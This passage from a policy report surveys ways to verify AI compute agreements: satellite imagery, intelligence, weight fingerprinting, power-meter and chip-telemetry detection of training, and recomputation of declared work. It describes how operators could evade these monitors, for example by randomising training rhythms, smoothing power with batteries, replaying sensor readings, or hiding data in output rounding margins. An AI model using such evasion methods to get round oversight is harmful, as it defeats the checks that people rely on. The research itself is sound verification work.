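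Epoch AI used these clues to build its timeline. The first building had moving fans in June 2025. In March 2026 a second had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was visible, so Epoch AI didn't count it as running at full capacity. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building had moving fans on 18 August. For the fourth, Epoch AI took the September date of a local government notice of completion, allowed three months for installing servers, and put the opening in December. The second building could have started up at any time in the ten weeks between the March and May images. A government with its own satellites could look more often, but clouds would still cause gaps.

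Moving fans show that a building is producing heat, or perhaps that engineers are testing the cooling, but not how hard the chips are working. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts can't determine fan speed, and considers satellite images better for tracking construction than for tracking later activity. Epoch AI counts a building's whole estimated capacity once it judges the building fully operational, so its figures describe how much computing the chips could do, not how much they are doing.

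Exhaust gases can give a more direct measure of activity at sites that burn gas for their own electricity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes satellite measurements of pollution from one such site, Colossus 2. Researchers averaged the plume of nitrogen dioxide downwind of the turbines, calculated the turbines' emissions from it, and corrected the result against measurements from the chimneys of American power plants. The method shows that the generators are running, but only if the turbines lack the catalytic equipment that removes most of these gases. It would not work for a data centre that takes its power from the grid.

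Thermal images could work at more sites, and Wasil and colleagues consider them promising even for concealed data centres, because so much heat is difficult to hide. The Federation of American Scientists suggests looking for warm roofs, chillers and substations with HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across, but it leaves testing this to future research. If the method works, repeated images might show that an operator had switched a whole building off. That would be useful under an agreement that required chips to sit idle, but much less useful under one that banned training and allowed inference, since both produce heat.

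Data from the electricity grid have a similar limit. A state might obtain them by espionage, and Wasil and colleagues think it could then roughly estimate how many FLOP a site had completed. Economists have similarly compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth to test the official figures. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that power draw alone doesn't identify an AI data centre. Ten thousand H100s draw a steady 10 megawatts or so, but a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine might too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in its own country, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Meters inside the data centre could record much finer changes in power, but installing them requires the operator's agreement.

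### Records, sources and intercepts

Documents can provide some of the information that images don't, such as who owns a site and what chips it contains. Customs records might show that a country was importing more AI chips than its declared data centres could use. Financial records might reveal the buyer. Both become less informative as China makes more of its own chips, and a buyer can conceal its identity by using intermediaries.

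The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence company Strider and the Washington policy group SCSP, identifies 856 organisations taking part in China's construction of AI data centres. At least 88 had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. The report also projects a total capacity of more than 750 × 10^18 FLOP per second, well above the official targets. That forecast includes planned sites, and Strider has a commercial interest in the subject.

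Job advertisements are another source. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) describes one in which the developer Z.ai claims to have trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. If so, the Ascend chips at Horinger are more likely to be serving users than pretraining a frontier model, although Huawei designed the site's servers for both. The advertisements don't show how many chips a company has or how it divides their time between training and inference.

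A human source could answer that question directly. Hundreds of people usually work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. Any of them might know when a run began and what it was for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates intelligence from human sources as highly feasible and ready for use within a year. Intercepted messages from developers, data centres and chip makers could provide similar information.

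Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They include national intelligence among their six main layers of verification but call its effectiveness unclear, because a state can restrict a secret project to a few carefully chosen and closely watched people. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a state could hide a data centre from satellites. But hiding one costs money and requires builders and suppliers, some of whom might talk. Other countries also can't easily check intelligence findings, because an agency that publishes its evidence may expose its source. If the agency keeps the evidence secret, they have to take its accusation on trust.

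### How good have intelligence estimates been?

States have a mixed record of estimating rivals' secret weapons, with some estimates too high and others too low. In the late 1950s American agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs helped to correct this belief in a "missile gap", and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Missiles on fixed launch sites were large enough to count from space, as data centres are today.

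Intelligence agencies have done worse when the important activity took place indoors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a judgement that they would probably detect "the construction by another State of any significant facility" for undeclared nuclear work. Yet they largely missed the scale of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. In 2002 American intelligence made the opposite mistake when it concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

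States have also had successes. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed an enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies.

Covert nuclear tests can take a long time to detect, and much can remain in dispute afterwards. CNN's Cohen and Atwood report in *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test to push* that American agencies believe China has carried out at least one covert nuclear explosive test in recent years. If the agencies are right, Fist's statement that no signatory of the test-ban treaty has tested since 1996 is wrong. The assessment has fuelled a debate inside the agencies about whether Chinese nuclear strategy has changed. Months or years of uncertainty would be a serious problem in AI, where a training run may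 last only 90 days.

### Evidence in the finished model

In February 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The United States does not allow companies to export these chips to China without a licence. The official believed the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of them before releasing the model. The official gave no public evidence and didn't explain how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

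Technical evidence appeared in November, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Will DePue, who wrote the analysis, examined only model weights, the trained parameters that some developers publish for anyone to download. Before training begins, software fills a model's parameters with random-looking numbers that depend on a starting number, called the seed, and on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Someone who knows both can reproduce the numbers. Training changes the parameters but leaves faint traces of their initial values.

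DePue recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for a match. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026, matched Blackwell chips with 148 or 152 cores. Earlier models from the same companies matched the previous NVIDIA generation, Hopper. In a search of that size, the best match by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and DePue reproduced two of the matches on real Blackwell chips.

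This is strong evidence about the chips that created the initial values. The same chips probably went on to train the models, but this is unproven, since a developer could start a model on one machine and train it on another. Specially configured AMD chips could also produce the pattern, though DePue has ruled them out for one of the six models and thinks they are very unlikely for the others. The weights don't show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anybody broke export rules. The analysis therefore supports the official's claim about Blackwell chips, assuming it referred to the DeepSeek models released in April, but not the claim about Inner Mongolia.

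The method could also help verify an agreement to slow development, by showing whether a rival's new release required a fresh pretraining run. For example, DePue found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro began from the same seed as Kimi K3, so it may be the same model with additional post-training. But these comparisons require published weights, so a state breaking an agreement could avoid them by keeping its model secret. Even for DeepSeek, whose weights were published, the analysis came about seven months after the release.

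DePue's estimates of the size of these runs also show how little satellite images reveal about a data centre's current use. DePue estimates that Kimi K3, the largest, needed roughly 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, though the number could be as high as 8,000. Three thousand Blackwell chips have the computing power of about 7,500 H100s, or 9% of Horinger's estimated capacity. Epoch AI's estimate of that capacity could be wrong by several times that amount. A state watching from outside could therefore know roughly what its rival could train, and see new capacity coming a year or two ahead, yet miss a run of this size inside a data centre it had studied closely. To detect such a run, it would need measurements from inside the building or a well-placed source.

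## Can a power meter tell that a data centre is training a model?

Training on thousands of chips makes a data centre's electricity use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Several researchers have tried to use this rhythm for workload classification, which means inferring from measurements whether chips are training a model or doing something else. A meter on the site's power supply needs no access to the operator's code, data or model, and its readings don't pass through any chip the operator controls.

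### Why training has a rhythm

In pretraining, the chips work in step. They draw close to full power while they compute and much less while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while exchanging results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) puts the cycle at about a second, with 55 to 80% of it spent computing. If one job runs at several sites, all of them follow the same cycle, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026).

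During inference, unlike training, each group of chips follows its own changing schedule, because the software that serves a model adds and removes users' requests at every step of text generation. The groups' variations in power draw therefore partly cancel out. If 100 groups each vary by 1 megawatt independently, their total typically varies by about 10 megawatts, compared with 100 megawatts if they vary in step.

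The rhythm is strong enough to reach the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion, which contained power swings repeating about 0.4 times a second. Dominion's engineers first took them for a grid stability problem, then traced them to the workload of data centres. So a meter might not have to be inside the building. But a rival state or its utilities would own the grid instruments there, and a verifier would still need permission to install its own.

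### A simulated data centre

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how a site's power meter could detect training. They simulated a multi-chip facility because they had no measurements from a real one.

In the simulated AI workload, one main training run accounts for 90% of peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt finished models with a little extra training, use the rest. In the compliant version, inference replaces the main run and the small jobs stay. The verifier therefore has to detect one large repeating pattern in power use among several faint ones.

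The main run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second (hertz, or Hz), and its power falls by about 30% during each exchange of results. Jensen and colleagues' example has a much larger drop, of 80%, so in this respect the simulation may make detection harder than it would be in practice.

A real run doesn't keep a perfectly steady pace. Because the chips wait for one another, a single overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole cluster for anything from seconds to hours. To represent this, Kimpson and colleagues let the speed of each cycle depend on the last:

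gᵢ − 1 = 0.98 × (gᵢ₋₁ − 1) + a small random change

Here gᵢ is the speed of cycle i relative to the run's normal speed. Each cycle keeps 98% of the previous cycle's deviation, so the speed can drift from normal for a minute or so but tends to return.

Ko and Zhu's model doesn't cover inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of inference power. In it, power varies irregularly over a wide range of frequencies, with extra short bursts when the AI model processes a new request. They deliberately made these variations large to make the detector's task harder. The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second, with a small random error, and the detector examines five minutes of readings at a time.

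### How the tracker follows a drifting rhythm

The detector first turns the readings into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency over time. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds and, for each slice, calculates how strongly the power varies in 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. A training rhythm appears as a bright line, which is horizontal if the rhythm is steady and bends if it drifts.

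The next step is to compare each band with the others in the same slice:

L = ln(strength of this band ÷ median strength of all 23 bands)

A band of median strength has a contrast L of zero, and one ten times as strong has a contrast of 2.3. A change in the site's total power use doesn't affect L much, because each band is compared with the median of its own slice.

Finally, the detector looks for the best path through the grid. A path picks one band in every slice, and its score rewards bright bands and penalises jumps between them:

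V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

- N is the number of slices, here 36. Dividing by it makes the scores of short and long recordings comparable.
- kⱼ is the band that the path occupies in slice j.
- The first sum adds up the contrast along the path, one value for each slice.
- The second sum counts how many bands the path moves up or down between successive slices.
- λ is the penalty for each band moved, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1.
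- "max" means that V is the score of the best of all possible paths.

Suppose a training rhythm has a contrast of 2 in every slice. If it stays in one band, V is 2. If it moves by one band from each slice to the next, the penalties total 35 and V is (72 − 35)/36, or about 1.03. In one compliant example, the best path scored 0.73, because the bright spots from inference were scattered over the grid and a path had to jump between them. The alarm threshold was about 0.91, so both training runs would have triggered an alarm.

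The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying each one. It works through the slices in order and keeps only the best path to each band. Physicists already use it to search for submarines and for faint gravitational waves.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of compliant five-minute windows caused a false alarm. They tested the tracker on 200 windows at each amount of drift. Without concealment, it detected every run at moderate drift and 96% at the largest drift. An idealised test given the average spectra of both simulated workloads detected every run, so the tracker had little room to improve.

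Simpler methods that look for a peak at one fixed frequency did much worse. The better of the two detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. The drift spreads the peak over many frequencies until it no longer stands out.

The meter can sample fairly slowly. Two readings a second were enough, provided each reading averaged the power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast variations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. The grid instruments that Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe often take 30 or 60 readings a second.

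### What concealment costs

An operator that knows about the meter can try to disguise its training run. Kimpson and colleagues gave their simulated operator full knowledge of the detector and its threshold, and tested eight kinds of concealment in 46 settings. The detector still caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. In two others, the operator hid at most 24% of windows, and training took at least two and a half times as long.

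Making the rhythm extremely irregular was the only kind of concealment that worked well. Its strongest form hid 73% of windows, and another form hid 55%. Neither slowed the chips down, but the model learned less from the same computation. Kimpson and colleagues measured this loss by training a small language model with 30 million parameters. Training with the strongest form took 93% more compute to reach the same result, and training with the other took 267% more. On a fixed cluster, a 90-day run would take about 174 days with the strongest form and 330 with the other.

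A frontier run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier gets many chances to notice it. It can't simply raise the alarm at the first suspicious window, though. A compliant site has 288 windows a day, and at a 1% false-alarm rate about three of them would look suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows. They compared each window's score with the scores of 5,000 compliant windows and calculated

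p = (1 + number of compliant windows that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The verifier multiplies the values of e together and raises the alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 has an e of about 0.7, which reduces the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has an e of about 35, so two in a row are enough. The verifier can check the product at any time, and in theory the false-alarm rate for the whole run still stays at or below 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that rate.

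With this test, the verifier needed at most six hours to catch all 200 runs that used the less effective form. It caught 44% of those using the stronger form within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. More time would hardly have helped with the rest, because for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence didn't grow on average, and this test would probably miss them even over 90 days. Whether a run escapes depends largely on the speed of its rhythm, which the operator can partly control, so a determined cheater might escape detection more than 13% of the time.

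The extra compute that a disguise requires may deter cheating more than the risk of being caught in the first day does. It would make a secret run slower or larger, and a larger run is easier to notice by other means. But nobody knows whether training a frontier model would lose as much efficiency as training one with 30 million parameters. Kimpson and colleagues also searched only part of the range of disguises, and a state preparing to break an agreement would have time to look for one that needs less compute.

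### Other loads with the same rhythm

An alarm from the tracker means something at the site uses electricity in a regular cycle. To find out what besides training could cause an alarm, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model. The loads included a program unrelated to AI, a power controller and a stream of user requests arriving in regular bursts. Three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker, designed to separate training from inference, misclassified all five as training at least 97% of the time.

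Such loads also occur outside simulations. The researchers measured a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on an NVIDIA A100 chip, which came from the chip's own power management. This rhythm should matter less at a large site, where thousands of chips would produce it out of step with one another. Compliant inference could be more of a problem, because chips may work in regular cycles when an operator sets aside a group of servers to read long documents or runs a model over a large set of test questions.

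A verifier could list the harmless rhythms at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with interference from their own instruments. The verifier would need access to the equipment to compile the list, and the tracker would then be less useful at the listed frequencies. Without the list, the verifier would have to inspect the site or ask for an explanation after each alarm.

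Under a pacing agreement, a training rhythm would often be quite legitimate. What would matter is the size of the run, and power measurements are poor evidence of that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much hidden computation a perfect energy meter could rule out. The energy it records is a sum:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

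The verifier sees only the total energy used. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format and also on the values being multiplied. The power drawn by an idle chip also varied. An operator could therefore declare work that would plausibly use a lot of energy, do it in a way that uses less, and use the difference for something else.

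Kimpson, Baker and Graham use β for the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter readings can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format. In the worst case β was 1.16, which can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. This upper limit assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 on the same scale. When they added strong restrictions, including letting the verifier repeat the declared work, β fell to 0.059.

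Even that would leave room for a sizeable hidden run at a large site. At its peak speed, the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the same share applied, an operator could hide about 4.6 × 10^25 of them, several times the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic now recommends. Power metering might show that a site is training, but it isn't enough by itself to enforce a compute threshold.

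### Measurements closer to the chip

A site meter combines the power use of thousands of chips into one reading. A probe on a single chip records much finer detail, and several researchers have tested such measurements on real hardware.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and trained a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference and computing unrelated to AI. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

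Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't have. The speed of the chip's memory probably limits this step, so the arithmetic units have less to do and the power briefly dips. Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 Hz, and the classifier did almost as well when the researchers discarded most of their readings, so a cheaper probe might be enough.

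They then tested four disguises, each time training a classifier on three and testing it on the fourth. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest one, which confines training to a small part of the model and mixes it with inference, only 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the dip raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule in response to this disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a new one. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69%.

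Chips also contain sensors that report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these quantities once a second on nine types of NVIDIA chip. Rahman works at MIRI, which drafted the treaty with compute thresholds discussed earlier. Using about 1,400 recordings, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings without training, so a cluster of thousands of chips would produce constant false alarms unless the verifier combined the readings.

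Rahman and Tajdari took turns as attacker and defender for five rounds. In each round, they invented new ways to disguise training, measured how well these worked, and retrained the classifier on them. New disguises often succeeded at first and almost always failed after retraining. In the last round, the attacker could study the previous round's classifier, and some of its disguises evaded that classifier up to 94% of the time. A classifier retrained on the other disguises, but not on the one being tested, recognised it 43 to 87% of the time.

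The classifier was better at spotting disguises that spread the work over several chips, recognising at least 99.6% of them. This is encouraging, since frontier training needs thousands of chips and leaves traces in the traffic between them, but the tests used at most eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari also point out that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, which no disguise can change. But a verifier could use this only if it knew how many tokens the chips had processed.

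The main weakness of the built-in counters is that the operator's software reports their readings. A cheating operator could replay readings from an earlier day of genuine inference. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results depend on tamper-resistant sensors and signed readings, which chips don't yet provide. An external probe avoids this problem but requires regular access to the hardware.

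Both classifiers learn to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a detector to recognise the operator's declared work and flag everything else, so a verifier can build it without examples of disguised training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, and the detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows with training, including five kinds of disguised training. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

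The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time. The false-alarm rate on a busy chip could be as high as six an hour. Serving real customers also involves many models and changing demand, and the verifier would have to record every kind of declared work in advance and supervise those recordings closely. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recordings, the detector could accept later training as normal, without any sign of a problem. The verifier could check for this by running known training from time to time, but Kimpson found that the detector can pass such a test and still miss better-hidden runs.

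The same experiment casts some doubt on the 97% figure. Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to the new recordings, which came from the same type of chip. The one trained on disguised examples classified all the declared prompt reading, a normal part of inference, as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Differences in the recording equipment may explain some of these errors, but a classifier that works in one laboratory may still need new examples, and perhaps new thresholds, at every site.

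| Study | Measurement | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of the whole site, at least twice a second | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of windows detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | 27% of windows, but 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one chip, 10 million times a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy in three classes | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
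| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in counters, once a second | Nine types of chip, at most eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Kimpson | Current of one chip, compared with declared work | One H200 | At least 99.9% of windows detected | At least 99.9%, but with no disguise designed against this method |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different recordings, time windows and definitions of success. The chip-level results come from small jobs on real hardware, and the site-level result comes from a simulation of large jobs. Nobody has yet published a test in which an outside meter monitors a real frontier-scale run that the operator is trying to hide.

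### Would the rhythm survive at a real site?

Kimpson and colleagues call their reliance on simulated data the main limitation of their work. They plan to measure real training on many chips with an outside meter, but don't yet have the equipment. Ko and Zhu based the simulation of training on published measurements, and data centre engineers found its output realistic. The simulation of inference hasn't been compared with real measurements, though the false-alarm rate depends on it.

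Some real rhythms may also be slower than the simulated ones. The tracker's search range starts at 0.3 Hz and includes Dominion's 0.4 Hz. But in a power recording that Jensen and colleagues used for their tests, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart, or at 0.045 Hz. The time between updates depends on the size of the model, the batch and the cluster. If an operator updates a trillion-parameter model after every 40 million tokens, each update needs about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That would take the 100,000-chip cluster six seconds, so the rhythm would be 0.17 Hz, which is also below the tracker's range. A verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms, but it would need longer slices. For a 22-second cycle, each slice would have to last nearly two minutes instead of 16 seconds.

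A run that uses only a small part of a site would also be harder to detect. The classifiers in the simulation recognised a run that used half of the power while unrelated work used the rest. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share to 20%, the tracker still raised the alarm every time. However, they gave the freed power to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms. Will DePue estimates that Kimi K3 would have needed about 9% of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. The simulation doesn't show whether a meter could detect a run of that size among inference work.

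An operator might also smooth out the rhythm for innocent reasons, because rapid swings in power strain generators, transformers and the data centre's own equipment. Drew Baglino, whose company makes equipment to manage these swings, told Fortune that a 1-gigawatt site may briefly draw 1.5 gigawatts (*AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, 2026). Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the utility Southern Company now limits swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts where a data centre connects to the grid. The 50,000-chip job in the earlier example swings by 28 megawatts, so it would probably need smoothing to comply.

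Manufacturers are already building the equipment. NVIDIA offers chips that limit how quickly their power use can change and keep it above a set minimum. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype for a single rack that uses batteries and filters to spread a sudden drop in power over 30 seconds or more.

Partly smoothing the power swing may do little to hide training. In the simulation, removing half of the swing around one frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 to 100% of the swing around a frequency near the middle of the search range roughly halved the rate, to between 45 and 63%. A battery large enough to absorb the whole swing would leave an outside meter with nothing to detect and would not slow training, but the operator would have to pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost in charging.

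The verifier could place a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training run. This would be fairly simple at a site with one large battery. If the smoothing happens inside each rack or chip, the verifier needs many more sensors much closer to the hardware, and loses the main practical advantage of a site meter.

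Training that isn't synchronised is a more basic problem. Kimpson and colleagues studied only runs in which all the chips work in step. Developers can let groups of chips work more independently, usually with some loss of efficiency, which weakens or eliminates the common rhythm. Much of reinforcement learning, which the simulation doesn't include, already works this way, and only the machines that update the model would probably produce a training rhythm. A meter that detects only the updates would badly underestimate such a run, since electricity use can't show whether generated text goes to customers or back into training.

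## Can an operator prove what its chips were doing?

Power readings can suggest that a site is training a model, but they can't identify the model or give the size of the run. The operator knows both, so a verifier could ask it to declare its work and then check the declaration. The main way to check is recomputation, which means repeating a random sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. Unlike the current probe that Kimpson tested, recomputation can show whether a particular model produced the recorded output from a particular input.

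### Repeating a sample of the work

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters in their memory, and the developer would log the run's code, data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could later collect some of the snapshots and ask the developer to show which run had produced them. To test the answer, they would repeat a short stretch of training from one logged version of the model and compare the result with the next logged version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* draws on Shavit's proposal for one of its main ways of showing that a data centre has not carried out a large run.

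The trusted cluster could be much smaller than the one it checks. Suppose the developer of the earlier 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP run logged 10,000 versions of the model, or one every 13 minutes. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could then repeat the training between two consecutive versions in about 22 hours.

Newer designs also cover inference, and they rely on network traffic instead of snapshots. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, follows a user's request through such a system:

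1. The operator declares the program that its servers run, including the model, the software versions and the settings.
2. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, record everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. They convert the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the data, and send only these to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the original data and lists which hashes belong to which piece of work.
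4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching inputs and outputs to trusted machines inside the data centre, which keep the contents secret from the verifier.
5. These machines recalculate the hashes to confirm that the operator has not changed the data.
6. They run the declared program on the inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

If the data are missing or give the wrong hash, the operator has failed the check. A different output is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya does not resolve how two rival states would determine which it was.

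A fairly small sample is enough to catch widespread cheating:

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that a verifier who checks 3,200 records has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records. If 5% were false, 59 checks would give a 95% chance. These chances don't depend on the size of the data centre, but the calculation assumes that a false record always fails its check.

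Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a gateway for every link between a data centre and the outside world. Besides recording hashes, it would rewrite the technical labels on network traffic and even out its timing, since an operator could hide messages in the labels or the timing. They have published only a design so far, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Network taps are common. For example, Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt.

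Taps around a data centre would make it hard to get the results of secret work out, but wouldn't directly prevent the work. For inference, the verifier could put taps around groups of a few hundred chips. Training involves far more traffic between groups, so the verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its fastest internal links, probably recording only random samples.

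Recomputation could also expose reinforcement learning. The model changes with every update, so the text it generates soon stops matching the output of the fixed model the operator declared. But if the operator uses the declared model's output to train a different model, every check will pass.

### Why exact matches are difficult

Two machines can correctly run the same calculation and get slightly different answers, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

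AI chips add up thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). A different order can give a slightly different sum. That can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

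A verifier that insisted on identical text would therefore accuse honest operators. If it tolerates differences, a dishonest operator can hide something among them.

Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by checking one token at a time. The trusted model reads the prompt together with the operator's output and, at each position, calculates which token it would have chosen after the same preceding text. One difference then doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the operator and the verifier also have to use the same seed, which gives them the same random numbers. The software picks the token with the highest total z:

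z = model's score for the token + T × random number for the token

gap = z of the verifier's token − z of the operator's token

The temperature, T, sets how much the random numbers matter. The gap is zero if both choose the same token, usually small if rounding changed the outcome of a near tie, and can be large if the operator used a different model or settings.

In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly used a cheaper version of the model that relied on much less precise numbers. Checking a text also takes less chip time than generating it, because chips can process finished text three to five times as fast as they can produce it. However, when the researchers accepted results from two types of chip, outputs from honest providers varied more, and the smallest deviation they tested became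 harder to detect. The tests concerned software faults and providers cutting costs, so they are only indirect evidence about a state trying to hide a training run.

An operator could still hide some information in the remaining margin. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a thief could hide when smuggling a model's parameters out in its answers. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper's method limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the output could otherwise carry, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

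The margin may be avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs matched bit for bit if the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips all stayed the same. The only exceptions came from a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Of the conditions that must match, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as one whole number per pass through the model.

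Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip, so the verifier doesn't need the operator's hardware. Most tests covered separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, but one covered a complete pass through it. Exact matching would let the verifier use rounding errors as evidence. For example, adding undeclared requests to a batch often, but not always, changes the errors in the declared results.

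The result is promising for inference, but frontier models are far larger and Cankaya has not yet optimised the program for speed. These experiments also do not show that a verifier could reproduce training exactly across thousands of chips.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the repeated run. The operator would produce a mathematical proof that the declared program gave the recorded output, and the verifier could check it without seeing the model. Cankaya's *System Overview* reports that the zkLLM prototype took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take one chip about 30 days, or 30 chips about one day. That might be practical for a sample, although proofs for a frontier model would take longer. Current proofs also use whole numbers and don't reproduce the chips' rounding errors,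 so the margin would remain.

### Limits on communication

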